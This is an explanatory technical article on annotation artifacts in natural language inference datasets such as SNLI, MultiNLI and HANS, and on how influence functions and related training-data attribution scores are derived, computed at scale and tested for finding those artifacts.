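# Using influence scores to find annotation artifacts in NLP training data

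## Annotation artifacts and how they mislead text classifiers

An annotation artifact is a feature of a text dataset that correlates with the labels only because of how people collected the data. If the people who wrote the "contradiction" examples for a dataset often used the word "nobody", a classifier can predict "contradiction" from that word alone and usually be right. Researchers can look for artifacts using influence scores, which estimate how much a single training example supported or opposed a model's prediction on one input. If the most influential training examples share a pattern, the model may have learned that pattern.

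Much of the research on artifacts concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how the two relate. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely false, and *neutral* if it might be true. For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock", since one woman and two men make three. It contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral, because the premise doesn't give her reasons for selling them.

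### How the cues get into the data

These sentences come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used nearly the same method to build MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, from travel guides to telephone calls. Only five of the genres occur in its training set, so it has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

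The labels are mostly sound. For about 57,000 SNLI pairs, four more workers chose a label, and the majority of the five votes agreed with the original author 91.2% of the time. The trouble lies in what people write when they have to invent sentences to order. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that workers fell back on a few quick recipes:

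- For a contradiction, negate something. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of this label. So is "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo.
- For a neutral sentence, add a purpose, a cause or a detail that the premise leaves open. This brings in purpose clauses, "because", and modifiers such as "tall" and "sad".
- For an entailment, generalize. A dog becomes an "animal", a guitar an "instrument", an exact number "some" or "at least".

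The instructions probably encouraged this. Their sample caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possible) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). The first answer contains a generalization and the second a purpose clause, and both are common in the corpus. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) repeats the count with two-word phrases and reports that "nobody is" occurs only with contradiction, while "a human" is associated with entailment and "waiting for" with neutral.

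Sentence length is also a cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, whereas 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer.

### Guessing the label without the premise

To measure how well these habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf tool that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs. A classifier can't infer how the hypothesis relates to a premise it never sees, so on data without artifacts it should do little better than always choosing the most frequent label.

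| Test set | Most frequent label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

A very simple program given only the hypothesis can solve about two thirds of SNLI and over half of MultiNLI. In parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural model the same way on ten NLI datasets. The model did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of them and reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI.

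To study how artifacts affect full NLI models, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "Easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" examples, which it got wrong. The best of the three models they tried, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. On matched MultiNLI, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap is consistent with their conclusion that such models rely heavily on artifacts, but the evidence is indirect, since a hypothesis that the classifier got wrong may be hard for other reasons. DIIN's 72.7% is also far above the one-third expected by chance, so it was using some information from the premise. *HypoNLI* (2020) describes the same weakness on hard examples in the pretrained models BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa.

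Language models seem to produce stronger annotation artifacts than crowd workers do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B essentially the same instructions as the SNLI workers. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the generated datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 pairs.

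Dataset builders now routinely run the hypothesis-only test. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29, below the chance level of 33.3, and takes this as a sign of robustness against simple artifacts. But the test used prompted chat models that had not been trained on the dataset and so could not have learned its particular cues. Their low scores are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than low scores from a trained classifier would be.

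Other tasks have the same problem. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) lists earlier findings that fact-verification classifiers can often judge a claim without the evidence, and that many question-answering items meant to need two steps need only one.

### A definition

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines an artifact broadly enough to cover all these cases. Let f(x) be 1 if the input x has a certain feature and 0 otherwise, and let y be the label. Let D be the distribution the training data come from, and D* the ideal distribution, which represents the task as we want a model to learn it. The feature f is an artifact if f(x) and y correlate in D but not in D*.

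Sampling from D* is usually impractical, but a dataset that someone else built by a different method can serve as a rough substitute. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained hypothesis-only models on one dataset and tested them on others, scoring them by AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A model trained on SNLI scored 0.85 on SNLI but 0.51 on JOCI, a dataset in which automatic systems produced the hypotheses and people only supplied the labels, so the SNLI cues were almost no help there. A model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46 on JOCI, which means its cues were slightly misleading. On SICK, another dataset where people only judged the pairs, both models stayed above 0.6. Some of the cues therefore do carry over, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether part of the pattern is natural.

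Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single feature in a language understanding task should carry any information about the label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. On this view, even the link between "amazing" and a positive film review is spurious, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Someone who just wants to sort real film reviews would disagree, and Gardner and colleagues grant that the correlation is useful for that purpose. What counts as an artifact therefore depends on what one wants from D*. The dispute hardly arises for NLI, because few people would defend a model that answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis mentions a cat.

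Pezeshkpour and colleagues also distinguish granular artifacts, which are single units such as the word "nobody", from abstract ones, which are patterns across the input. The standard example of an abstract artifact is lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Many workers apparently wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise.

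The definition concerns only the data. A model trained on D may use the correlation for all, some or none of its predictions.

### HANS, a test that punishes one shortcut

A challenge set is a collection of test examples on which a model that relies on a known artifact will fail. The best known in NLI is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built to expose reliance on lexical overlap (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019). They had counted 2,158 examples in the MNLI training set that support the rule "if all the hypothesis's words are in the premise, answer entailment", and only 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak counter-evidence, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could label them correctly with a second shortcut about negation and keep the first.

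McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs in HANS from 30 sentence templates. Every word of each hypothesis occurs in its premise, but in half of the pairs the premise does not entail the hypothesis. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". The pairs fall into three groups of 10,000. In the first, the hypothesis rearranges or selects words from the premise, as in that example. In the second, it is an unbroken sequence of words from the premise, such as "The lawyer danced" from "The senator near the lawyer danced". In the third, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "The actor slept" from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist".

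Four models trained on MNLI answered "entailment" nearly every time. The strongest was BERT, with 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, where a coin flip would score 50%, it did as follows:

| Relation of hypothesis to premise | Pairs that are entailments | Pairs that are not |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

On pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctors and the lawyer, BERT scored 0%.

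The models' mistakes leaned toward one label, and the difficulty of the sentences alone probably does not explain that. The sentences may be hard, since workers on Mechanical Turk scored 76% on a sample, well below the 92% that an earlier study had found for MNLI, although three linguists scored 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so their mistakes did not lean toward either label.

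McCoy and colleagues also added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, about 8% of its size, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100% in every category. So the architecture could handle such sentences, but the original training data had too few examples that required it to. The fix was partly superficial, however. When they withheld the passive sentences labeled as entailment but kept similar ones labeled as non-entailment, BERT scored 0% on the withheld group, probably because it had learned a new shortcut about passives.

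The basic failure is easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training reaches 84.6% accuracy on matched MNLI but about 9.5% on HANS pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without being entailed by it. The margin of error on the second figure is as large as the figure.

### Two statistics that need no model

McCoy and colleagues had to suspect lexical overlap before they could build HANS. For single words, a simple count over the training data can produce the suspects. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

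$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}=\log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}$$

In the portion of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak used, 93% of the occurrences of "Nobody" are in contradictions. With three equally frequent labels, p(c) is 1/3, so the PMI is log(0.93 ÷ 0.333), or 1.03 with natural logarithms. A word that appears equally often under each label has a PMI of 0.

The number of occurrences plays no part in this formula, so a word that occurs once gets the highest possible score. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI, which pulls rare words towards 0. Gardner and colleagues proposed a significance test instead. If a word occurs n times, and a share p̂ of those occurrences carry the label in question, then

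$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where p₀ is the share one would expect if the word gave no information, 1/3 for SNLI. "Nobody" occurs 592 times, so the denominator is √(0.222 ÷ 592), about 0.0194, and z is (0.93 − 0.333) ÷ 0.0194, about 30.8. The table below compares it with another real word and two invented ones.

| Word | Occurrences | Share with the label | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
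| "Nobody" | 592 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 30.8 |
| "sleeping" | 1,747 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 44.9 |
| invented common word | 20,000 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 20.0 |
| invented rare word | 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.4 |

PMI ranks the rare word first, even though a single occurrence isn't evidence of a correlation. The z-statistic ranks it last and shows that the common word's slight lean is a clear deviation from chance. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words of SNLI at a significance level of 0.01, with a strict correction for the number of tests, which gave a z threshold of about 5. A very large number of words passed, many more than a PMI ranking would suggest. The words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", ordinary words that can introduce purpose clauses.

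They also offer a simple model of how the leans arise. With two labels, an annotator draws examples from an unbiased source and, with probability r, discards any example that pairs a certain word with label 0. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share with label 1 is 1/(2 − r), which is one half if r is 0 and two thirds if r is 0.5. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way does not change the lean. Since z grows with the square root of n, a bigger dataset will have more words past the threshold.

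A person still has to judge whether a feature with a high z is an artifact. In data on whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun, Gardner and colleagues found that "have" followed by "of" predicts the answer almost perfectly. They do not count this as an artifact because English grammar nearly determines the answer.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out a more basic limit that both statistics share. The statistics are computed without reference to any model, so they cannot show that a model uses the cue. Gardner and colleagues tested whether a model does in a separate experiment, giving single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI and comparing words with high and low z. The high-z words raised the average probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the label. Gardner and colleagues admit that one-word inputs are very unnatural. A more direct test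 is to edit the cue in a real input and check whether the prediction changes.

The other limit is that counts of single words miss abstract patterns. No single word in "The lawyer visited the doctors" indicates a label, and the overlap appears only when someone compares the hypothesis with the premise. A researcher can compute z for overlap, or for any other f(x), but only after thinking of it. *UNMASK* gives a tentative estimate of how much these missed patterns matter. With a training method that discounts known cues, BERT scored about 40% on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs when the cues came from PMI, and about 54% when they included patterns across both sentences. The 54% figure varied by about 19 points either way, and the PMI figure came from a more limited set of runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

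Influence scores instead start with a trained model and one of its predictions. Suppose a model trained on MNLI predicts "entailment" for the example about the doctors and the lawyer. Influence scores help identify which of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs led to this prediction and what those pairs have in common.

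## How an influence score is computed

The most direct way to learn how a training example affected a prediction is to delete the example, train the model again and compare the two predictions. Doing this for every training example in MNLI would take 392,702 training runs. An influence function estimates the outcome of all those runs from one trained model. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

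### Deriving the influence function

A model has parameters θ, and the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly it does on an example z. For a classifier, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the label, so it is close to 0 when the model is confident and right. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

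Koh and Liang start by giving one example z a small extra weight ε and asking where the minimum moves:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\,\{R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\}$$

Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to deleting it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

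Let Δ be the distance the parameters moved, θ̂_ε − θ̂. If ε is small, Δ is small too, and each gradient at the new point is roughly its value at the old point plus its rate of change times Δ. The rate of change of ∇R is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. This gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\left[H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta\approx 0$$

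Two terms now drop out. The first, ∇R(θ̂), is zero because θ̂ was the minimum before the extra weight. The product of ε and Δ is negligible because both are small. Solving for Δ and dividing by ε gives the effect on the parameters:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The last step is the chain rule. If p is the probe example, the input whose prediction we want to explain, then its loss changes at the rate

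$$\frac{dL(p,\hat\theta)}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla L(p,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient of the loss on training example z determines the direction in which z moves the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, taking into account how the change would affect the loss on the other training examples. The parameters move very little in directions where the average loss curves steeply and a lot in directions where it is flat.

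Koh and Liang show what goes wrong without the inverse Hessian, using a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. All training images with the same label as the test image seem helpful, because pixel values are never negative and so two images can't have a negative dot product. Many of these images turn out to be harmful when the inverse Hessian is included.

### The sign, and whose label

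The last formula is positive when extra weight on z raises the probe's loss, which is when z works against the prediction. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, reverse the sign and compute the probe's loss for the label ŷ that the model actually predicted. Writing g_p and g_z for the gradients of the probe and the training example, their influence score is

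$$\mathcal{I}(z,p)=-\frac{dL_{\hat y}}{d\epsilon}=g_p^\top H^{-1}g_z$$

A positive score means z supports the prediction, so deleting z should make the model less confident. The estimated rise in the probe's loss after deletion is the score divided by n.

The choice of label matters when the model is wrong. Suppose a model wrongly answers "entailment" for the example about the doctors and the lawyer. The training pairs behind that mistake get positive scores if we use the predicted label, but negative scores if we use the correct one, because they make the right answer less likely. In a classifier with two labels, switching between them reverses the whole ranking. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses the correct label, so scores from the two papers mean the same thing only where the model was right.

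Han and colleagues also standardize the scores for each probe by subtracting their mean over the training set and dividing by their standard deviation. A training example with a standardized score of 0 therefore has average influence, which may not be zero.

### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose a logistic model has two features, a "core" feature that should decide the label and a "cue" that is an artifact. The model gives each feature an illustrative weight of 1, adds them, and converts the total t to the probability of "positive" using σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The probe has core 0 and cue 1, so its total of 1 comes entirely from the cue, and the model predicts "positive" with probability 0.73.

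For this kind of model, the gradient of an example with features x and label y (+1 or −1) is

$$g=-y\,\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\,x$$

The middle factor is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. For the probe it is 0.269, so the gradient is −0.269 × (0, 1) = (0, −0.269). The table shows the scores of four training examples with and without the inverse Hessian. Without it, the score is the dot product of the two gradients.

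| Example | (core, cue) | Label | Gradient | Dot product | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | positive | (−0.119, −0.119) | +0.03 | +0.36 |
| B | (1, 0) | positive | (−0.269, 0) | 0 | −0.22 |
| C | (0, 1) | negative | (0, 0.731) | −0.20 | −2.81 |
| D | (−1, 0) | negative | (−0.269, 0) | 0 | −0.22 |

In the dot-product column, the two examples that contain the cue are at opposite ends. A supports the prediction because it pairs the cue with "positive", and C opposes it because it pairs the cue with "negative". B and D lack the cue and score 0. So when a model relies on an artifact, examples containing it can fill both ends of the ranking.

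For the last column we need the Hessian. In logistic regression it is the average over the training examples of σ(t)σ(−t) times the matrix xxᵀ, which here gives

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.125&0.026\\0.026&0.075\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}8.66&-3.02\\-3.02&14.31\end{pmatrix}$$

B and D now have slightly negative scores, although neither contains the cue. Upweighting B raises the core weight, so the model can classify A correctly with a smaller cue weight. The cue weight therefore falls, which weakens the probe's prediction. The −3.02 in the inverse Hessian represents this trade-off, which a plain dot product omits.

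These numbers illustrate the arithmetic but are not reliable forecasts of what retraining would do. The derivation assumes that the model has been trained to a minimum, where the average gradient is zero, but at weights (1, 1) the average gradient is about (−0.16, 0.15). A model trained on only these four examples would have a negative weight on the cue and would classify the probe as negative. Koh and Liang show that when a model is close to a minimum, the remaining gradient adds the same constant to every example's estimated effect on the parameters. Examples can then still be compared, and standardizing the scores removes the constant. The weights in this example are not close to a minimum, so that result does not apply.

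Four examples are also too few for the small-ε approximation. Dividing C's score by 4 gives a predicted drop of 0.70 in the probe's loss if we delete C, but the loss is only 0.31 and can't go below 0. Deleting one example from a dataset of 10,000 is a much smaller change.

### What BERT forces on the method

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that the model has been trained to that point. BERT's loss is not convex, and people often stop its training early. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, and then the Hessian's inverse no longer gives the step back to a minimum.

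The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. If the curvature in some direction is μ, the inverse then uses 1/(μ + λ) instead of 1/μ. A large enough λ makes the curvature positive in every direction, so the inverse is well defined. But as λ grows relative to the real curvatures, the damped inverse approaches a constant times the identity matrix, and the score approaches the plain dot product of the gradients, losing the Hessian's information. Han and colleagues set λ to 0.003 so that the computation would converge in reasonable time.

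The other obstacle is the size of the matrix. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) estimates that storing the full matrix for BERT would take about 12 petabytes. Koh and Liang avoid forming it. For each probe, they compute one vector, s = H⁻¹g_p, and take its dot product with the gradient of every training example.

To find s they use LiSSA, a method for approximating the product of an inverse Hessian and a vector by random sampling. It rests on the same series that works for ordinary numbers:

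$$\frac{1}{h}=1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\dots$$

If h is 0.5, the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. For matrices, the procedure starts with v₀ = g_p and repeats

$$v_j=g_p+(I-\hat H_j)\,v_{j-1}$$

where Ĥ_j is the Hessian on a few randomly drawn training examples. Each step needs only the product of that Hessian with a vector, and computing this costs about as much as computing a gradient. If the curvature is too large for the series to converge, one scales the loss down first. Koh and Liang average several runs to reduce the noise from sampling. For BERT, Han and colleagues did a single run of 2,500 steps with 8 examples per step and a scaling factor of 10,000.

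Even this is slow, so researchers also train fewer parameters. Han and colleagues froze the first 8 of BERT's 12 layers, trained only the last 4 and the output layer, and used 10,000 training examples. Scoring all of them for one typical probe still took about 10 minutes on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. If the time grew in proportion to the dataset, scoring all of MNLI for one probe would take about six and a half hours.

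Pezeshkpour and colleagues restricted the calculation to certain layers. One probe took about 5 minutes on an older GPU with the top five layers of a BERT sentiment classifier, but less than 0.01 seconds with only the final linear layer. Running the five-layer version on all 1,821 test sentences in their dataset would have taken about six days.

Freezing layers is a different compromise from leaving trained layers out of the calculation. A frozen layer does not change in training, so the score misses no effect of training there. If the lower layers were trained and the calculation skips them, the score leaves out any effect a training example had on the model through those layers. The loss seems small in this case, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the five-layer and last-layer scores rank training examples very similarly. But both scores are approximations, and they could be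 wrong in the same way.

### Cheaper relatives

Several other scores avoid some or all of this work. In the table, f_z and f_p are the embeddings of the training example and the probe, the vectors the model feeds into its final layer.

| Score | Formula | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | $g_p^\top H^{-1}g_z$ | nothing |
| Gradient dot product | $g_p^\top g_z$ | the Hessian |
| TracIn | $\sum_i \eta_i\, g_p(\theta_i)^\top g_z(\theta_i)$ | the Hessian, but it adds earlier stages of training |
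| Gradient cosine | $\dfrac{g_p^\top g_z}{\lVert g_p\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert}$ | the Hessian and the sizes of the gradients |
| RelatIF | $\dfrac{g_p^\top H^{-1}g_z}{\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert}$ or $\dfrac{g_p^\top H^{-1}g_z}{\sqrt{g_z^\top H^{-1}g_z}}$ | the size of z's overall effect on the model |
| Representer points | $\alpha_z\, f_z^\top f_p$ | the Hessian, the probe's loss and everything below the last layer |
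| Embedding similarity | $\cos(f_z,f_p)$, $f_z^\top f_p$ or $-\lVert f_z-f_p\rVert^2$ | the Hessian, the losses and the labels |

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives TracIn from changes in the probe's loss during training. Suppose step t uses example z and moves the parameters by −η_t g_z, where η_t is the step size. To a first approximation, the probe's loss changes by the dot product of g_p and that movement, so it falls by η_t g_pᵀg_z. The influence of z is the sum of these reductions over all the steps that used z. In the idealized version, which uses the exact changes in loss, the scores of all training examples sum to the total fall in the probe's loss over training.

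The approximation for a single step is good if the steps are small. In a small network for handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. But replaying every step is impractical, so TracInCP adds up gradient dot products at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Late in training the loss flattens and the gradients shrink, and in the digit network one checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the step-by-step scores better than the final one. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also warns that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

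An influence function estimates what would happen without a training example, whereas TracIn measures how much the probe's loss fell when training used that example. Pruthi and colleagues argue that the first approach misleads when a dataset contains near copies, since deleting one copy changes almost nothing even if the copies matter together. This matters for artifacts because thousands of examples may carry the same cue. TracIn's theoretical weakness is that its ideal form assumes training uses one example at a time with the simplest kind of gradient descent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls that assumption unrealistic because practical training uses batches and more complex update rules.

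Representer points, a method from 2018, apply to models whose last layer is linear and trained with a penalty on large weights. At a minimum of the training objective, the model's output for a probe is exactly a sum of contributions from the training examples. The contribution of a training example z is the similarity between its embedding and the probe's, multiplied by a factor α_z that depends on how far the model's output for z is from z's label. Representer points explain the model's output for a label, while the other gradient-based scores explain the loss.

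Embedding similarity is the fastest method of all, at under 0.0001 seconds per probe in the comparison by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. They caution that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence. If we treat the two features as the embedding, for instance, example C is identical to the probe and has a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible, but its gradient cosine is −1 because its label is the opposite of the predicted one.

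When the labels match, the cosine similarity of two examples' gradients can equal that of their embeddings. Han and Tsvetkov use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the last-layer weights for the shared label y. This gradient is (p(y) − 1)f, where p(y) is the probability the model gives to y and f is the example's embedding. Dividing each gradient by its length reduces the factor p(y) − 1 to −1, and the two examples' minus signs cancel, leaving the cosine similarity of the embeddings. Ranking training examples by this score is therefore a similarity search among those with the same label.

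### Why normalization matters

The gradient formula in the worked example includes the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The gradient is therefore close to zero when the model classifies an example confidently and correctly, and long when the model gets it badly wrong. This is why C's gradient is more than four times as long as A's. In real data, a mislabeled or very odd example can have a gradient so long that its dot product with almost any probe is large.

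Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often the same training examples are selected for different test images. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of objects, and found the five most supportive training examples for each of 10,000 test images, which makes 50,000 selections in total. Ordinary influence functions selected only 4,869 different examples, and the model gave their correct labels a mean probability of 0.511. RelatIF selected 26,430 different examples on average, with a mean probability of 0.928.

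RelatIF limits how much an example may change the model as a whole. The first formula in the table ranks examples by how much they would change the probe's loss if the parameters could move only a fixed distance. The second fixes the expected squared change in the loss instead, and divides by the square root of the example's self-influence, which is its influence on its own loss. Geometrically, both formulas replace the length of a projection with the cosine of an angle. Gradient cosine also uses the cosine of an angle, but without the Hessian.

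In the worked example, the gradient cosines are 0.71 for A, −1 for C and 0 for B and D. A's cosine is below 1 because half of its gradient is on the core weight, which the probe doesn't use. Also dividing the second RelatIF formula by the probe's own term turns it into a cosine, which is 0.73 for A, −1 for C and −0.27 for B and D.

A training example should be among those that most strongly support the model's prediction on that same example. Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked this on text by using each training example as its own probe and counting how often it came first in its own ranking.

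| Score | Sentiment data | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.01% | 0.0% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01% | 0.0% |
| RelatIF | 95.8% | 92.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 95.9% | 92.5% |
| Embedding dot product | 0.73% | 1.30% |
| Embedding cosine | 100% | 100% |

Normalization accounts for nearly all of the difference between scoring methods here, and the Hessian has almost no effect. Without normalization, the same few examples with very large gradients ranked first for every probe. The embedding dot product has a similar problem because it gives higher scores to long embeddings.

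Whether to normalize depends on the purpose. A mislabeled example with a huge gradient may have shifted many predictions, and Barshan and colleagues accept that someone debugging a model may want to see it. Normalized influence is usually better for finding artifacts, because if every probe returns the same odd examples, their common features reveal little about why the model made any particular prediction.

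### Estimators for larger models

Most recent work keeps the Hessian in some form and tries to reduce the computation it requires. A common first step is the Gauss-Newton approximation, which replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from the training gradients. If G is the matrix with one training gradient per row, then H ≈ GᵀG + λI, and this approximation always has an inverse.

EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, uses the structure of each layer's gradients to approximate the inverse Hessian. ASTRA (2025) uses EK-FAC to reduce the number of steps needed in a series like the one in LiSSA. Both methods still have to process the gradient of every training example. LoGRA (2024) shrinks each gradient by random projection, stores the result and reuses it for every new probe. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the stored gradients further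 by keeping two thin matrices whose product approximates each gradient, and retains only the main directions of the Hessian.

The comparison of methods used GPT-2 small, a language model roughly the size of the BERT models above (124 million parameters), with about 233,000 training examples from Wikipedia. The quality column gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data.

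| Method | Quality | Storage | Time for 487 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large setting | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, large setting | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small setting | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Embedding similarity | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

Dropping the Hessian hurt the results here. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, by contrast, found that influence functions and gradient dot products rank BERT's training examples in much the same order, and suggested that the Hessian may be unnecessary. The two studies differ in the model, task and layers they covered, and heavy damping could also make the two rankings look alike, so a finding about one model may not hold for the other.

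Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. After a one-time computation to get and store every training gradient, 1,000 probes took about 4 to 14 minutes, depending on the setting. By these figures, scoring all of MNLI for hundreds of probes should be feasible with a BERT-size classifier, although Li and colleagues did not test one.

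Two other projects from 2026 try to avoid most of the gradient work. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small encoder to imitate a larger model's influence rankings, so scoring a large dataset no longer takes a gradient for each example. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) uses interpretable structures inside the model to calculate influence, and reports that a simple approximation performs comparably and runs more than ten times as fast. The method was developed partly because scores for a single test example can favor training examples with similar syntax over those with similar meaning. That tendency may be useful to someone looking for a shortcut like lexical overlap. Software is also becoming easier to find, with libraries such as Bergson and *dattri-LLM* (2026) built for attribution in large language models.

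## Whether influence scores predict the effect of removing examples

An influence score predicts how removing a training example would change a model. Researchers usually test this by removing the training examples that a method ranks highest for a probe, retraining the model on the rest, and measuring the retrained model's confidence in the original prediction. If confidence falls no further than it does after removing random examples, the ranking has failed the test.

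### Removing a tenth of the training data

Han and colleagues ran this test on BERT models trained on 10,000 examples each. Their probes were 50 sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 sentiment dataset) and 30 HANS pairs. For each probe, they removed 1,000 training examples at a time, chosen in four ways, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table gives the average change in confidence, in percentage points.

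| Removed examples | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.00 (±1.12) | −11.62 (±2.09) |
| Most opposing | +0.17 (±0.50) | +2.01 (±1.44) |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30 (±0.54) | +1.01 (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67 (±0.54) | +0.13 (±1.07) |

The evidence is strong for the supportive end of the ranking but weak for the opposing end. On sentiment, removing the opposing examples hardly changed confidence, though it left confidence 1.84 points higher than removing random ones did. On inference, it raised confidence by 2 points, but removing examples that supposedly had no effect raised it by 1. Part of the reason may be that a model that is already 97% confident can gain only 3 points. Either way, someone looking for artifacts should trust the opposing end less, and that is where examples that contradict a cue ought to appear.

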